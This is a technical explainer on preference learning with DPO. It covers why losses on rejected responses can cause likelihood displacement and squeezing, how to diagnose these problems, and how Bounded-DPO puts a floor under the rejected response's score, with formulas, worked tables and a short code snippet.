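# Bounded and clipped losses for rejected examples in preference learning

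## How a rejected response enters the training loss

Preference learning is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between responses rather than from responses to imitate. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, x, and two responses. A human annotator or another language model has judged one response better (the chosen response, y_w) and the other worse (the rejected response, y_l). Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that falls as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. This loss can fall because the chosen response has become more probable or only because the rejected response has become less probable, and training can keep lowering the rejected response's probability long after this stops being useful.

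Several research groups have limited how much a rejected response can affect the model. Most of their methods modify Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used loss for preference pairs, so this section starts with DPO's formula and where the rejected response appears in it.

### From preference pairs to DPO

A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and assigns a probability to each next token given everything before it. The probability of a whole response y of T tokens is the product of these:

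π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The formulas below use log-probabilities because the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. The probability of a whole response is very small. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰ and a log-probability of about −139.

The usual pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning, which raises the log-probability of good example answers and uses no rejected responses. A frozen copy of the resulting model becomes the reference model, π_ref. Preference learning then trains the policy, π, which starts out identical to the reference.

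In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers next fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r(x, y). They fit it under the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952 and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

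The function σ, the sigmoid, rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses that the policy produces. It grows as the policy drifts from the reference, and a larger β penalizes this drift more heavily.

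DPO is a shortcut through this procedure. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed, the objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by β and reversing its sign leaves the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β, which training should make as small as possible. The reward can move inside the logarithm, and the whole expression becomes the KL divergence between π and one particular distribution, minus a constant. That distribution is

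π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions coincide, so π* is the best policy. The formula is useless as it stands, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Solved for the reward, however, it reads

r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

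and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The Z terms cancel. With the policy in training put in the place of π*, the reward model's own loss turns into a loss on the policy:

m = β · ( log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − log[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

L = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Each bracketed logarithm is a log-ratio: it is zero at the start, positive for a response that has gained probability since then and negative for one that has lost it. The margin, m, is β times the difference between the two, and the loss falls as the margin grows. (The derivation has conditions, among them a reference model that gives every response some probability; Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, worked out which penalties other than KL permit the same substitution.)

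The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as training in the manner of supervised learning, with no separate reward model, which makes it attractive in practice. Early results were also good. Rafailov and colleagues reported that, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm usually used for this kind of training.

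DPO's loss has no separate KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the constraint enters implicitly, through the reference model. In the original objective, the penalty covers whatever the policy produces, so it penalizes drift towards any odd response. DPO lacks this broader coverage because its loss depends on only two responses per pair. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves that the derivative of a pair's loss with respect to the probability of a response is non-zero only for the chosen and the rejected one.

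### One weight for both responses

The gradient of the loss gives the direction and size of each update. By the chain rule, the loss changes with the margin at the rate −σ(−m), and the margin changes with the model's parameters through the two log-probabilities, each multiplied by β. Hence

∇L = −β σ(−m) · [ ∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x) ]

Training steps in the opposite direction, which raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. A single number, β σ(−m), multiplies both. On the rejected side this number is the rejected weight, and in plain DPO it always equals the weight on the chosen side. (Readers who check the derivation in the appendix of Rafailov and colleagues will find the sigmoid's argument printed with the two responses swapped, which would make the weight grow as a pair becomes better separated. The gradient in their main text is the right one.)

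Before the first update, the margin is zero and the weight is exactly β/2. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) confirmed this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the size of the initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% across a twentyfold range of β. The weight then shrinks as the margin grows, and rises towards β for pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong.

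How quickly the weight shrinks depends on β and the length of the responses. The weight falls to half its starting value when the margin reaches log 3, about 1.1. With β at 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, this requires the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one to grow about 59,000-fold (3¹⁰) relative to the reference model. For a rejected response of 200 tokens, a drop of about 5% in each token's probability is enough. The change per token must be far larger when an answer has only one or two tokens, so the weight hardly moves during ordinary training.

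DPO's fading weight thus already limits how strongly it pushes down rejected responses. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with an unlikelihood baseline, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without such a weight. The baseline was usable on simple film-review prompts, but on Reddit summaries it repeated the word "when" dozens of times. They left it out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its output was meaningless. Later proposals for capping rejected responses are motivated by the suspicion that DPO's weight fades too late or too little.

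### Four quantities that papers call "unbounded"

Much of the literature justifies a cap by saying that something in DPO is unbounded. Papers describe at least four different things this way and often confuse them, but only some are unbounded.

A small example keeps them apart. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, drew the DPO loss as a contour map for a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Suppose that β is 0.1, that the chosen response stays at 0.4, and that only the rejected response loses probability. The formulas above then give these values:

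| Rejected probability | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Rejected weight | Derivative in the rejected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (start) | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | −2.3 | 0.23 | 0.585 | 0.044 | 4.4 |
| 0.001 | −4.6 | 0.46 | 0.489 | 0.039 | 39 |
| 0.000001 | −11.5 | 1.15 | 0.275 | 0.024 | 24,000 |

The rejected log-ratio has no lower limit, because each tenfold cut in the response's probability subtracts another 2.3 and the probability can always fall further. It has an upper limit because a probability cannot exceed 1.

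The loss never goes below zero, whatever the value of β, as Kruzhilov notes. It has no upper limit, because it is roughly −m for a pair with a large negative margin m. As the probability of the rejected response approaches zero, the margin goes to infinity and the loss tends to zero, as the table suggests, contrary to Cho and colleagues' statement that a rejected probability of zero "leads to an unbounded loss". The unlikelihood baseline, by contrast, has a loss with no lower limit, so training can reduce it without limit by pushing the probability of one response towards zero.

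The rejected weight cannot exceed β. In the table, it falls only from 0.050 to 0.039 as the response becomes a hundred times less likely.

That leaves the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected probability itself, which is the rejected weight divided by that probability. Here there is a true divergence. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, wrote x₁ and x₂ for the chosen and rejected probabilities, each divided by its reference value, and found

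∂L/∂x₂ = β x₂^(β−1) / ( x₁^β + x₂^β )

Dividing by the reference probability gives the last column of the table. As x₂ approaches zero, the expression grows without limit if β is below 1, approaches a constant if β equals 1, and goes to zero if β is above 1. β is usually between 0.1 and 0.5, so the expression usually diverges. Feng and colleagues also showed that the derivative on the chosen side is smaller by the factor x₂/x₁, and concluded that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones. *SGDPO* (2025) restates this analysis to motivate a new method.

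Training adjusts a language model's parameters rather than its response probabilities directly, and a change in parameters alters a probability in proportion to that probability: ∇π = π · ∇log π. When the chain rule is applied, this factor of π cancels the small probability in the denominator of the loss derivative, leaving the rejected weight times ∇log π(y_l | x). *InfoPO* (2025) overlooks this cancellation when it describes the gradient norm as "extremely large" for a rejected probability near zero and says that a substantial parameter update follows. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise claims that dividing by the probability amplifies updates for responses that are already unlikely, and Cho and colleagues describe the updates as unbounded.

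A weaker version of the claim is true. Models compute token probabilities from raw scores called logits, and the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits is close to zero when the token is almost certain and larger when it is unlikely. But the size of this gradient never exceeds √2, about 1.41, per token. In the example, with all other responses grouped as a third option, the rejected response's contribution to the gradient on the logits has a size of 0.055 at the start and 0.048 when the rejected probability has fallen to 0.001. It shrinks slightly while the derivative with respect to the probability grows 77-fold. A cap that only removes a division by zero from that derivative may still help, but the problem it addresses must be a gradient on the logits that persists for too long, since that gradient does not explode.

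### Why lowering the rejected response is enough

The margin depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses have changed relative to each other. Halving the rejected probability raises the margin exactly as much as doubling the chosen one, but in the example the rejected probability can be halved many more times than the chosen one can be doubled. If the rejected probability stays at 0.1, the chosen one can rise to at most 0.9, which lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.653. Cutting the rejected probability from 0.1 to 0.044 has the same effect without any increase in the chosen probability, and cutting it to 0.001 lowers the loss to 0.489.

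The loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. If the chosen response's probability drops from 0.4 to 0.2 while the rejected one's drops to 0.001, the loss is 0.517, still far below its starting value. The loss falls whenever the rejected response's probability shrinks by a larger factor than the chosen one's. Accordingly, Cho and colleagues found the lowest loss on their contour map along the whole edge where the rejected probability is close to zero, almost regardless of the chosen probability. A fall in the chosen response's probability during training meant to favour it is called likelihood displacement.

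The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, so any probability the chosen and rejected responses lose in total goes to other responses. If the chosen response stays at 0.4 and the rejected one falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the total probability of all other responses rises from 0.5 to 0.599. No term in the loss controls which of them gain probability. They may be better answers than either member of the pair, gibberish, or the output that was already most likely, which is called the squeezing effect.

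The example makes the argument look stronger than it is because the chosen response starts at a probability of 0.4, which can't increase much. A real chosen response of 200 tokens, with a probability around 10⁻⁶⁰, could gain up to 139 in log-probability before it reached certainty. In real training, then, the loss can fall because the rejected response becomes less likely, but the limit on the chosen response's probability doesn't force this to happen. How the two probabilities change depends on the model, the similarity of the two responses and the data.

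### Kinds of cap

A cap is any limit on the rejected response's influence, and its effect depends on which of the quantities above it limits. A clip stops the rejected response from contributing to the update past some threshold. A smooth bound reduces the influence gradually, without a threshold. A floor is the lowest value the rejected response's score can take in the loss, even if its real probability falls further. With a floor at 0.01 in the example, the rejected side could add at most 0.23 to the margin. A gate is a multiplier between 0 and 1, computed from the model's current probabilities, that scales the rejected term. At a rejected probability of 0.001, both responses have a weight of 0.039, and a gate of one half on the rejected gradient would reduce only the rejected weight, to 0.019.

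## Telling whether rejected responses dominate training

The margin depends only on relative changes, so neither it nor the loss shows whether the chosen or the rejected response is driving training. To find out, engineers have to record the log-probability of each response separately. They should use held-out pairs, because scores on training pairs also reflect memorised answers.

### What to log

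| Quantity | How to obtain it | Suggests trouble | Usually harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-probability | Sum over the response's tokens; also the average per token | Falls steadily while the margin grows | Rises, or dips and settles |
| Rejected log-probability | The same | Keeps falling long after the pair is well separated, or rises | Falls, then levels off |
| Log-probability of the top output | At each position of the chosen response, take the model's most likely token; add up their log-probabilities | Climbs fast while everything else falls | Changes slowly |
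| Log-probability of unrelated responses | Score paraphrases, answers to other prompts and ordinary sentences | All fall together | Little change |
| Shared coefficient, β σ(−m) | Compute it from each pair's margin | Still near β/2 when the rejected response has already fallen far | Shrinks as the pair separates |

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) used probes of this kind. They trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and regularly scored about a dozen types of response to 500 of the prompts. These included paraphrases of both answers, good answers to other prompts, and the chosen answer with its words shuffled.

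The shared coefficient needs reading together with the log-probabilities. Suppose that β is 0.1, and that since the start the chosen response has lost 5 in log-probability and the rejected one 12. The margin is then 0.7 and the coefficient 0.033, two thirds of its initial value, so the pair is still pushing hard. If the losses are 20 and 60, the margin is 4 and the coefficient has dropped below 4% of its initial value. If the two responses go on falling after that, updates on other pairs are mostly responsible. (A held-out pair has no weight in training, so the coefficient is worth logging on training batches too.)

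A fall in the chosen response's probability is not harmful in itself. Supervised fine-tuning may have made one exact wording unusually likely, and preference learning may then move some of that probability to equally good answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term likelihood displacement for this fall in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses can't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to read what the model now writes.

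### Where the lost probability goes

A language model turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. Ren and Sutherland worked out how the logits change when training only pushes down a single token y. In a step of size s, the logit of y falls by s(1 − p_y) and the logit of every other token i rises by s·p_i, so among the other tokens, those that are already likely get the largest boost.

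Take four possible next tokens and a step of size 1:

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.708 | 0.454 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.362 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.072 | 0.125 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.059 |

Pushing down the unlikely token D lowers its probability by less than 0.04, yet A's probability rises by almost 0.11. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, which lose probability even though the update didn't target them, a result known as the squeezing effect. Pushing down the likely token A instead raises the probability of all three other tokens.

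Ren and Sutherland proved that, in this setting, the probability of the rejected token always falls and the probability of the most likely other token always rises. The probabilities of the remaining tokens tend to fall, but not always. This tendency is stronger when the model's distribution is peaked and when the rejected token was already unlikely.

In a real pair, the chosen response offsets part of the rejected response's effect. Where the two responses have different tokens after the same text, the s·p_i terms cancel, and only the logits of those two tokens change. In the example, C would rise to 0.24 if C were chosen and D rejected. Once the responses diverge, the model conditions on different text for each, so the terms no longer cancel and the chosen response no longer offsets the effect of the rejected tokens.

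In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, the log-probability of the top output rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, while the other responses they tracked became less likely. The chosen response gained less during supervised fine-tuning, when it rose from −130 to −90. The top output is not necessarily a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the effect strengthens whatever bias the model already had and may explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

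They then tested the explanation, without capping the loss, by including the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning, so that DPO would no longer be lowering the probability of responses that were already unlikely. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than the baseline, winning 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude 3.

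*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses so poor that the pair's loss is already small. DPO gives a pair less weight as its loss falls, but the paper argues that this often fails to suppress the remaining gradient from easy negatives.

### The "3D-properties"

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe a similar decline under three headings. *Drastic drop* means the rejected response's probability changes much faster than the chosen one's. *Degradation* means DPO gradually stops influencing the chosen response and only suppresses the rejected one. *Dispersion* means probability shifts from both responses to responses outside the data.

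Yan and colleagues take derivatives with respect to probability, as Feng and colleagues did, so the divergence they find never reaches the model's parameters. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to choose among ten responses to each of four prompts, starting the chosen and rejected responses at a probability of 0.12. The chosen responses gained probability at first and later declined, while the two responses absent from the data gained. Yan and colleagues plotted the derivatives on an axis that runs to 10³⁸. Parameter gradients anywhere near that size would have ended training at once, but training continued. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the pattern in the probabilities than for their explanation of it.

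Yan and colleagues expect the lost probability to scatter randomly over unseen responses, whereas Ren and Sutherland expect it to collect on the model's most likely output. These predictions can be tested in a language model by measuring the log-probability of that output, but not in a toy model with only two unseen responses.

The study's language-model experiments compare on-policy responses, sampled from the model in training, with off-policy responses, taken here from a dataset's worked solutions and an older model. Before DPO, GPT-4 gave Baichuan2-13B full marks on 32.2% of mathematics problems. This rose to 37.1% after training on pairs with both responses on-policy, but fell to 26.8% when both were off-policy. The rejected log-probability also fell most slowly in the on-policy run, which fits the squeezing effect, since a model's own answers are not unlikely under that model. On the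 33-billion-parameter version, however, fully off-policy training did not lower the score, which rose from 44.5% to 46.6%, second to the on-policy run's 47.5%.

### Why similar responses fall together

Squeezing is worst for rejected responses that the model finds unlikely. A second mechanism affects responses that resemble each other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call it gradient entanglement. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, and C for the learning rate times the shared coefficient. One DPO step then changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

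Δ log π(y_w | x) ≈ C · ( ‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ )

Δ log π(y_l | x) ≈ C · ( ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖² )

The inner product ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ measures how far the two gradients point the same way. Subtracting the second line from the first gives C·‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so a small enough step always widens the margin. But the chosen response becomes more likely only if the inner product is below ‖g_w‖², and the rejected one becomes less likely only if it is below ‖g_l‖². Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was longer, and a large enough inner product then makes both responses less likely. If the chosen gradient is longer, both can become more likely, which is bad when the goal is to stop a model from giving unsafe answers.

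The formulas also show what a cap can do. Suppose that ‖g_w‖² is 4, ‖g_l‖² is 9 and the inner product is 5, and that a cap multiplies the rejected weight by k. In units of C, the chosen response changes by 4 − 5k and the rejected one by 5 − 9k:

| k | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain DPO) | −1 | −4 |
| 2/3 | +0.67 | −1 |
| 1/2 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

Reducing k moderately keeps the chosen response from becoming less likely, but reducing it too far makes the rejected response more likely. Yuan and colleagues propose setting k to the ratio of the gradient lengths, ‖g_w‖/‖g_l‖, which is 2/3 here. With this choice, the chosen response never becomes less likely and the rejected one never becomes more likely, because the inner product of the gradients cannot exceed the product of their lengths. The usable range of k narrows as the gradients become more parallel. When they are fully parallel,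 only one value remains, and it leaves both probabilities unchanged.

The gradients of chosen and rejected responses overlap because the responses share tokens. Consider two answers that differ in one word and then continue identically. For each later token, the chosen answer's gradient pushes up and the rejected answer's pushes down, but the two only partly cancel. If the model gives the shared token a probability of 0.9 after the chosen word and 0.7 after the rejected one, the downward push is stronger because the less certain token has the larger gradient. In Yuan and colleagues' simplified model, with only one alternative token at that position, the shared token's log-probability falls by 0.04 per unit of step size. The chosen version of the differing word gains about 1 if both versions started out equally likely. With more than about 25 such shared tokens, the chosen response's total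 log-probability therefore falls.

An experiment tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the probability of the chosen answer rose. It fell when "sentiment" was added to both answers, and fell further when "sentiment based on my judgement" was added instead. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the words shared by both answers were almost parallel.

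### A theorem without the overlap

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a DPO step raises a response's probability if its win rate in the data is higher than the win rate the current model implies, and lowers it if its win rate in the data is lower. The implied win rate is the average of σ(m) over the same comparisons. At first, this result seems to rule out displacement.

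For a chosen response that appears in one pair, the first win rate is 100% and the second is always lower, so the response's probability should never fall. This conclusion follows because the theorem's formula contains only the response's own squared gradient. For a single pair, it is Yuan and colleagues' formula with the inner product set to zero. Kim and colleagues' experiments show that this omission matters. One step on a single pair moved the probabilities of both responses in the expected directions, and also raised the probability of an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one. One step on the whole dataset lowered the probabilities of many chosen responses, which Kim and colleagues attribute partly to correlations in meaning between responses.

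The theorem still helps to recognise when a fall in a chosen response's probability is harmless. Suppose a mediocre answer appears in four pairs and wins one. Its win rate is 25%, but a policy that has not moved from the reference implies a win rate of 50%, so training should lower the answer's probability even though it is the chosen response in one pair.

### One pair is enough

If correlations across a dataset were the whole explanation, training on a single pair would be safe. Razin and colleagues tested the smallest possible case. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree in one token. After an epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly picked prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts per setting. The chosen token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. These figures are the largest drops reached during training,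 averaged over the ten runs:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "no"; "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no"; "yes", "yeah" |
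| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure"; "maybe", "no", "never" |

How far a response's probability falls is a poor measure of the harm. Llama's "Yes" lost almost all its probability, but that probability went to the same word with different capitalization or a leading space. Gemma's "No" lost much less, but some of that went to "yes". Answers with the opposite meaning gained probability when the chosen and rejected answers were close in meaning.

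Yuan and colleagues proved that single-token pairs behave well when the model's hidden embedding stays fixed. The hidden embedding is the vector the model computes from the text so far, and its inner product with each token's own vector, the unembedding, gives that token's logit. In ordinary training the hidden embedding moves too, in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the chosen token "No" has the vector (1, 0), the rejected token "Never" has (1, 1) and "Yes" has (−1, −0.5). The subtraction cancels the component that "No" and "Never" share, leaving (0, −1). Moving the hidden embedding by that amount lowers the logit of "Never" by 1, leaves that of "No" unchanged and raises that of "Yes" by 0.5.

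The displacement also appeared in models that had not been through supervised fine-tuning. It appeared with IPO too, a loss that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, so fixing the target margin does not prevent displacement.

### Finding the responsible pairs

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With H_w and H_l as the sums of the hidden embeddings over each response's tokens,

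CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

This score has the same form as the change in the chosen response's probability under gradient entanglement, but with the sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A high score predicts that the chosen response's probability will fall. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in two common preference datasets, took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles and trained a model on each subset. On UltraFeedback, the probability of chosen responses rose in the lowest-scoring subset and fell further with each higher-scoring one. Results on AlpacaFarm and with IPO were similar. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had given as the cause of the drop, predicted almost none of it. That need not contradict the sentiment experiment,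 since few pairs in a general dataset differ by a single word.

High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one. Nearly all of a model's hidden embeddings point in broadly similar directions, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. If every embedding were the same unit vector, the score would be T_w(T_l − T_w), where T_w is the length of the chosen response and T_l is the length of the rejected one. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalised version for filtering. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies a related idea to single tokens in a reinforcement-learning method, using an influence score to identify harmful tokens before an update.

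The most serious case came from safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe prompts, refuse more of them. They sampled two responses to each prompt from the model being trained, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one.

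DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts. The training was meant only to make the models refuse, so the drop was not an intended tradeoff for helpfulness. The models had written both responses in each pair, so squeezing from unlikely answers is a poor explanation for the drop. On-policy data did best in Yan and colleagues' experiments, but here it did not prevent the harm from pairs that were too similar.

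Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept, so the filter has to discard most of the data. Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following, where discarding so much data would be hard to justify.

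### A loss problem or a data problem

A run has a loss-shape problem when the loss keeps pushing down rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. It has a data problem when the pairs themselves point the update in a bad direction. A cap weakens the rejected response's push without changing its direction, so it addresses mainly the first. The findings above suggest checking in this order:

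1. Compare samples from the trained model and the reference model on the same held-out prompts. If quality has held up and the top output is not climbing steeply, the fall in the chosen response is probably benign.

2. Look at the coefficient at the point where chosen responses begin to fall. A loss-shape problem is likely if well-separated pairs still have a sizeable coefficient and their rejected responses are still dropping. If chosen responses fall from the first updates, a cap that takes effect only after a large drop will come too late.

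3. Rank the pairs by length-normalised CHES score and compare the top and bottom of the ranking. If the falls come mostly from the top, the pairs are too similar. Reading a few of them helps, because some may be near-ties in quality. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, gives an example in which the chosen answer has a reward of 0.95 out of 1 and the rejected one 0.91. Such pairs need filtering or relabelling.

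4. Compute the rejected responses' average log-probability per token under the reference model. If the damage comes from pairs with very low values, the model would never have written those responses, and squeezing is the likely cause. Samples from the model itself are better rejected examples. A cap can help here as well, since it weakens the push that does the squeezing.

5. Group the pairs by length difference. If the chosen response falls mainly where the rejected one is longer, balancing the lengths or averaging log-probabilities per token is a more direct remedy than a cap.

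6. Run a short training test with the rejected weight halved and the chosen weight unchanged. If the chosen response recovers and the rejected one still falls, a cap is worth tuning. If both now rise, the two gradients overlap too much for a cut of that size. A milder one may still work, but for nearly parallel gradients hardly any setting will separate the two responses, and the pairs have to change.

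## Putting a floor under the rejected response's score

In Bounded-DPO (BDPO), Cho and colleagues changed one term in DPO's loss. They replaced the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of that probability and the reference model's. The reference part never changes, so the mixture can't fall to zero, and the rejected response's score has a floor. With this change, at the recommended setting, the rejected weight starts training at half the chosen weight and shrinks further as the rejected response becomes less likely.

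### The loss and how to compute it

The mixture has one constant, λ, between 0 and 1:

π_mix(y_l | x) = λ π(y_l | x) + (1 − λ) π_ref(y_l | x)

L = −log σ( β log[ π(y_w | x) / π_mix(y_l | x) ] − β log[ π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

The comparison with DPO is easier after a rearrangement. Let r, without arguments, be the rejected response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The expression inside σ is then the margin

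m = β · ( log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − log( λr + 1 − λ ) )

DPO has log r in place of the last term. At the start r is 1 and both versions of the term are zero, so BDPO starts from the same loss as DPO. As r approaches zero, log r falls without limit, whereas log(λr + 1 − λ) stops at log(1 − λ), which is −0.69 for λ = 0.5. Setting λ to 1 gives DPO again, and setting it to 0 removes the rejected response from the loss. (The floor applies to only one of the two responses, so it is unclear whether the loss still solves the reward-plus-KL problem behind DPO; Pipano and colleagues look for the conditions that such modified losses must meet.)

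A program that computed the mixture from raw probabilities would fail on real responses. Single-precision arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, and a 200-token response may have a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. The program would round both parts of the mixture to zero and then take the logarithm of zero. The solution is to work with log-probabilities throughout, using the standard function

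logaddexp(a, b) = log(eᵃ + eᵇ) = max(a, b) + log( 1 + e^(−|a − b|) )

The second form is safe because its exponent is never positive. The whole loss takes four lines:

```
chosen   = logp_w - ref_logp_w
rejected = logp_l - ref_logp_l
floored  = logaddexp(rejected + log(lam), log(1 - lam))
loss     = -logsigmoid(beta * (chosen - floored))
```

Only the third line is new compared with DPO, and it adds no computation for the model. Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, and both methods took 6 hours and 10 minutes.

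### How fast the rejected weight falls

Differentiating the loss gives

∇L = −β σ(−m) · [ ∇log π(y_w | x) − k ∇log π(y_l | x) ], where k = λr / (λr + 1 − λ)

The chosen weight is β σ(−m), as in DPO, and the rejected weight is k times that, where k is the policy's share of the mixture. At λ = 0.5, k simplifies to r/(r + 1), which is 0.5 at r = 1, 0.091 at r = 0.1 and 0.0099 at r = 0.01.

The table below shows the results of BDPO with λ = 0.5 on the earlier example, where β is 0.1 and only the rejected response loses probability.

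| Rejected probability | Floored score | Margin | Loss (DPO's loss) | Chosen weight | Rejected weight (DPO's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (start) | 0 | 0 | 0.693 (0.693) | 0.050 | 0.025 (0.050) |
| 0.01 | −0.60 | 0.060 | 0.664 (0.585) | 0.049 | 0.0044 (0.044) |
| 0.001 | −0.68 | 0.068 | 0.660 (0.489) | 0.048 | 0.0005 (0.039) |
| 0.000001 | −0.69 | 0.069 | 0.659 (0.275) | 0.048 | 0.0000005 (0.024) |

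The loss treats the rejected response as if its probability never fell below 0.05. The rejected weight falls almost to zero, while the chosen weight barely changes. DPO keeps the two weights equal.

Cho and colleagues instead justify the floor by pointing out that the derivative with respect to the rejected probability no longer diverges, because it contains λ/π_mix(y_l | x) in place of DPO's 1/π(y_l | x). But that divergence never reaches the model's parameters, so the change that matters for training is the gate. Their bound is also of little use for long responses. If the reference probability is 10⁻⁶⁰, the derivative can still exceed 10⁵⁸.

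### Two consequences of the formula

Two further properties follow from the formulas by arithmetic. They are derivations, not experimental findings.

Lowering the rejected response's probability can add at most −β log(1 − λ) to the margin, which is 0.069 at λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. If the chosen response's probability doesn't change, the loss can only drop from 0.693 to 0.659. Reducing the loss further requires making the chosen response more probable.

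Once the gate has closed, the update is β σ(−m) ∇log π(y_w | x), which is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response with a variable weight. The weight halves when the chosen response's log-probability has risen by about 10.3, or 5% per token over 200 tokens. BDPO therefore still slows down as the policy moves away from the reference, unlike fine-tuning with a constant weight.

Whether this resemblance to fine-tuning is a drawback depends on how much the model could have learned from the rejected responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, and that the quality of the rejected ones may not always be critical. If that is right, a method that soon stops using the rejected responses may lose little.

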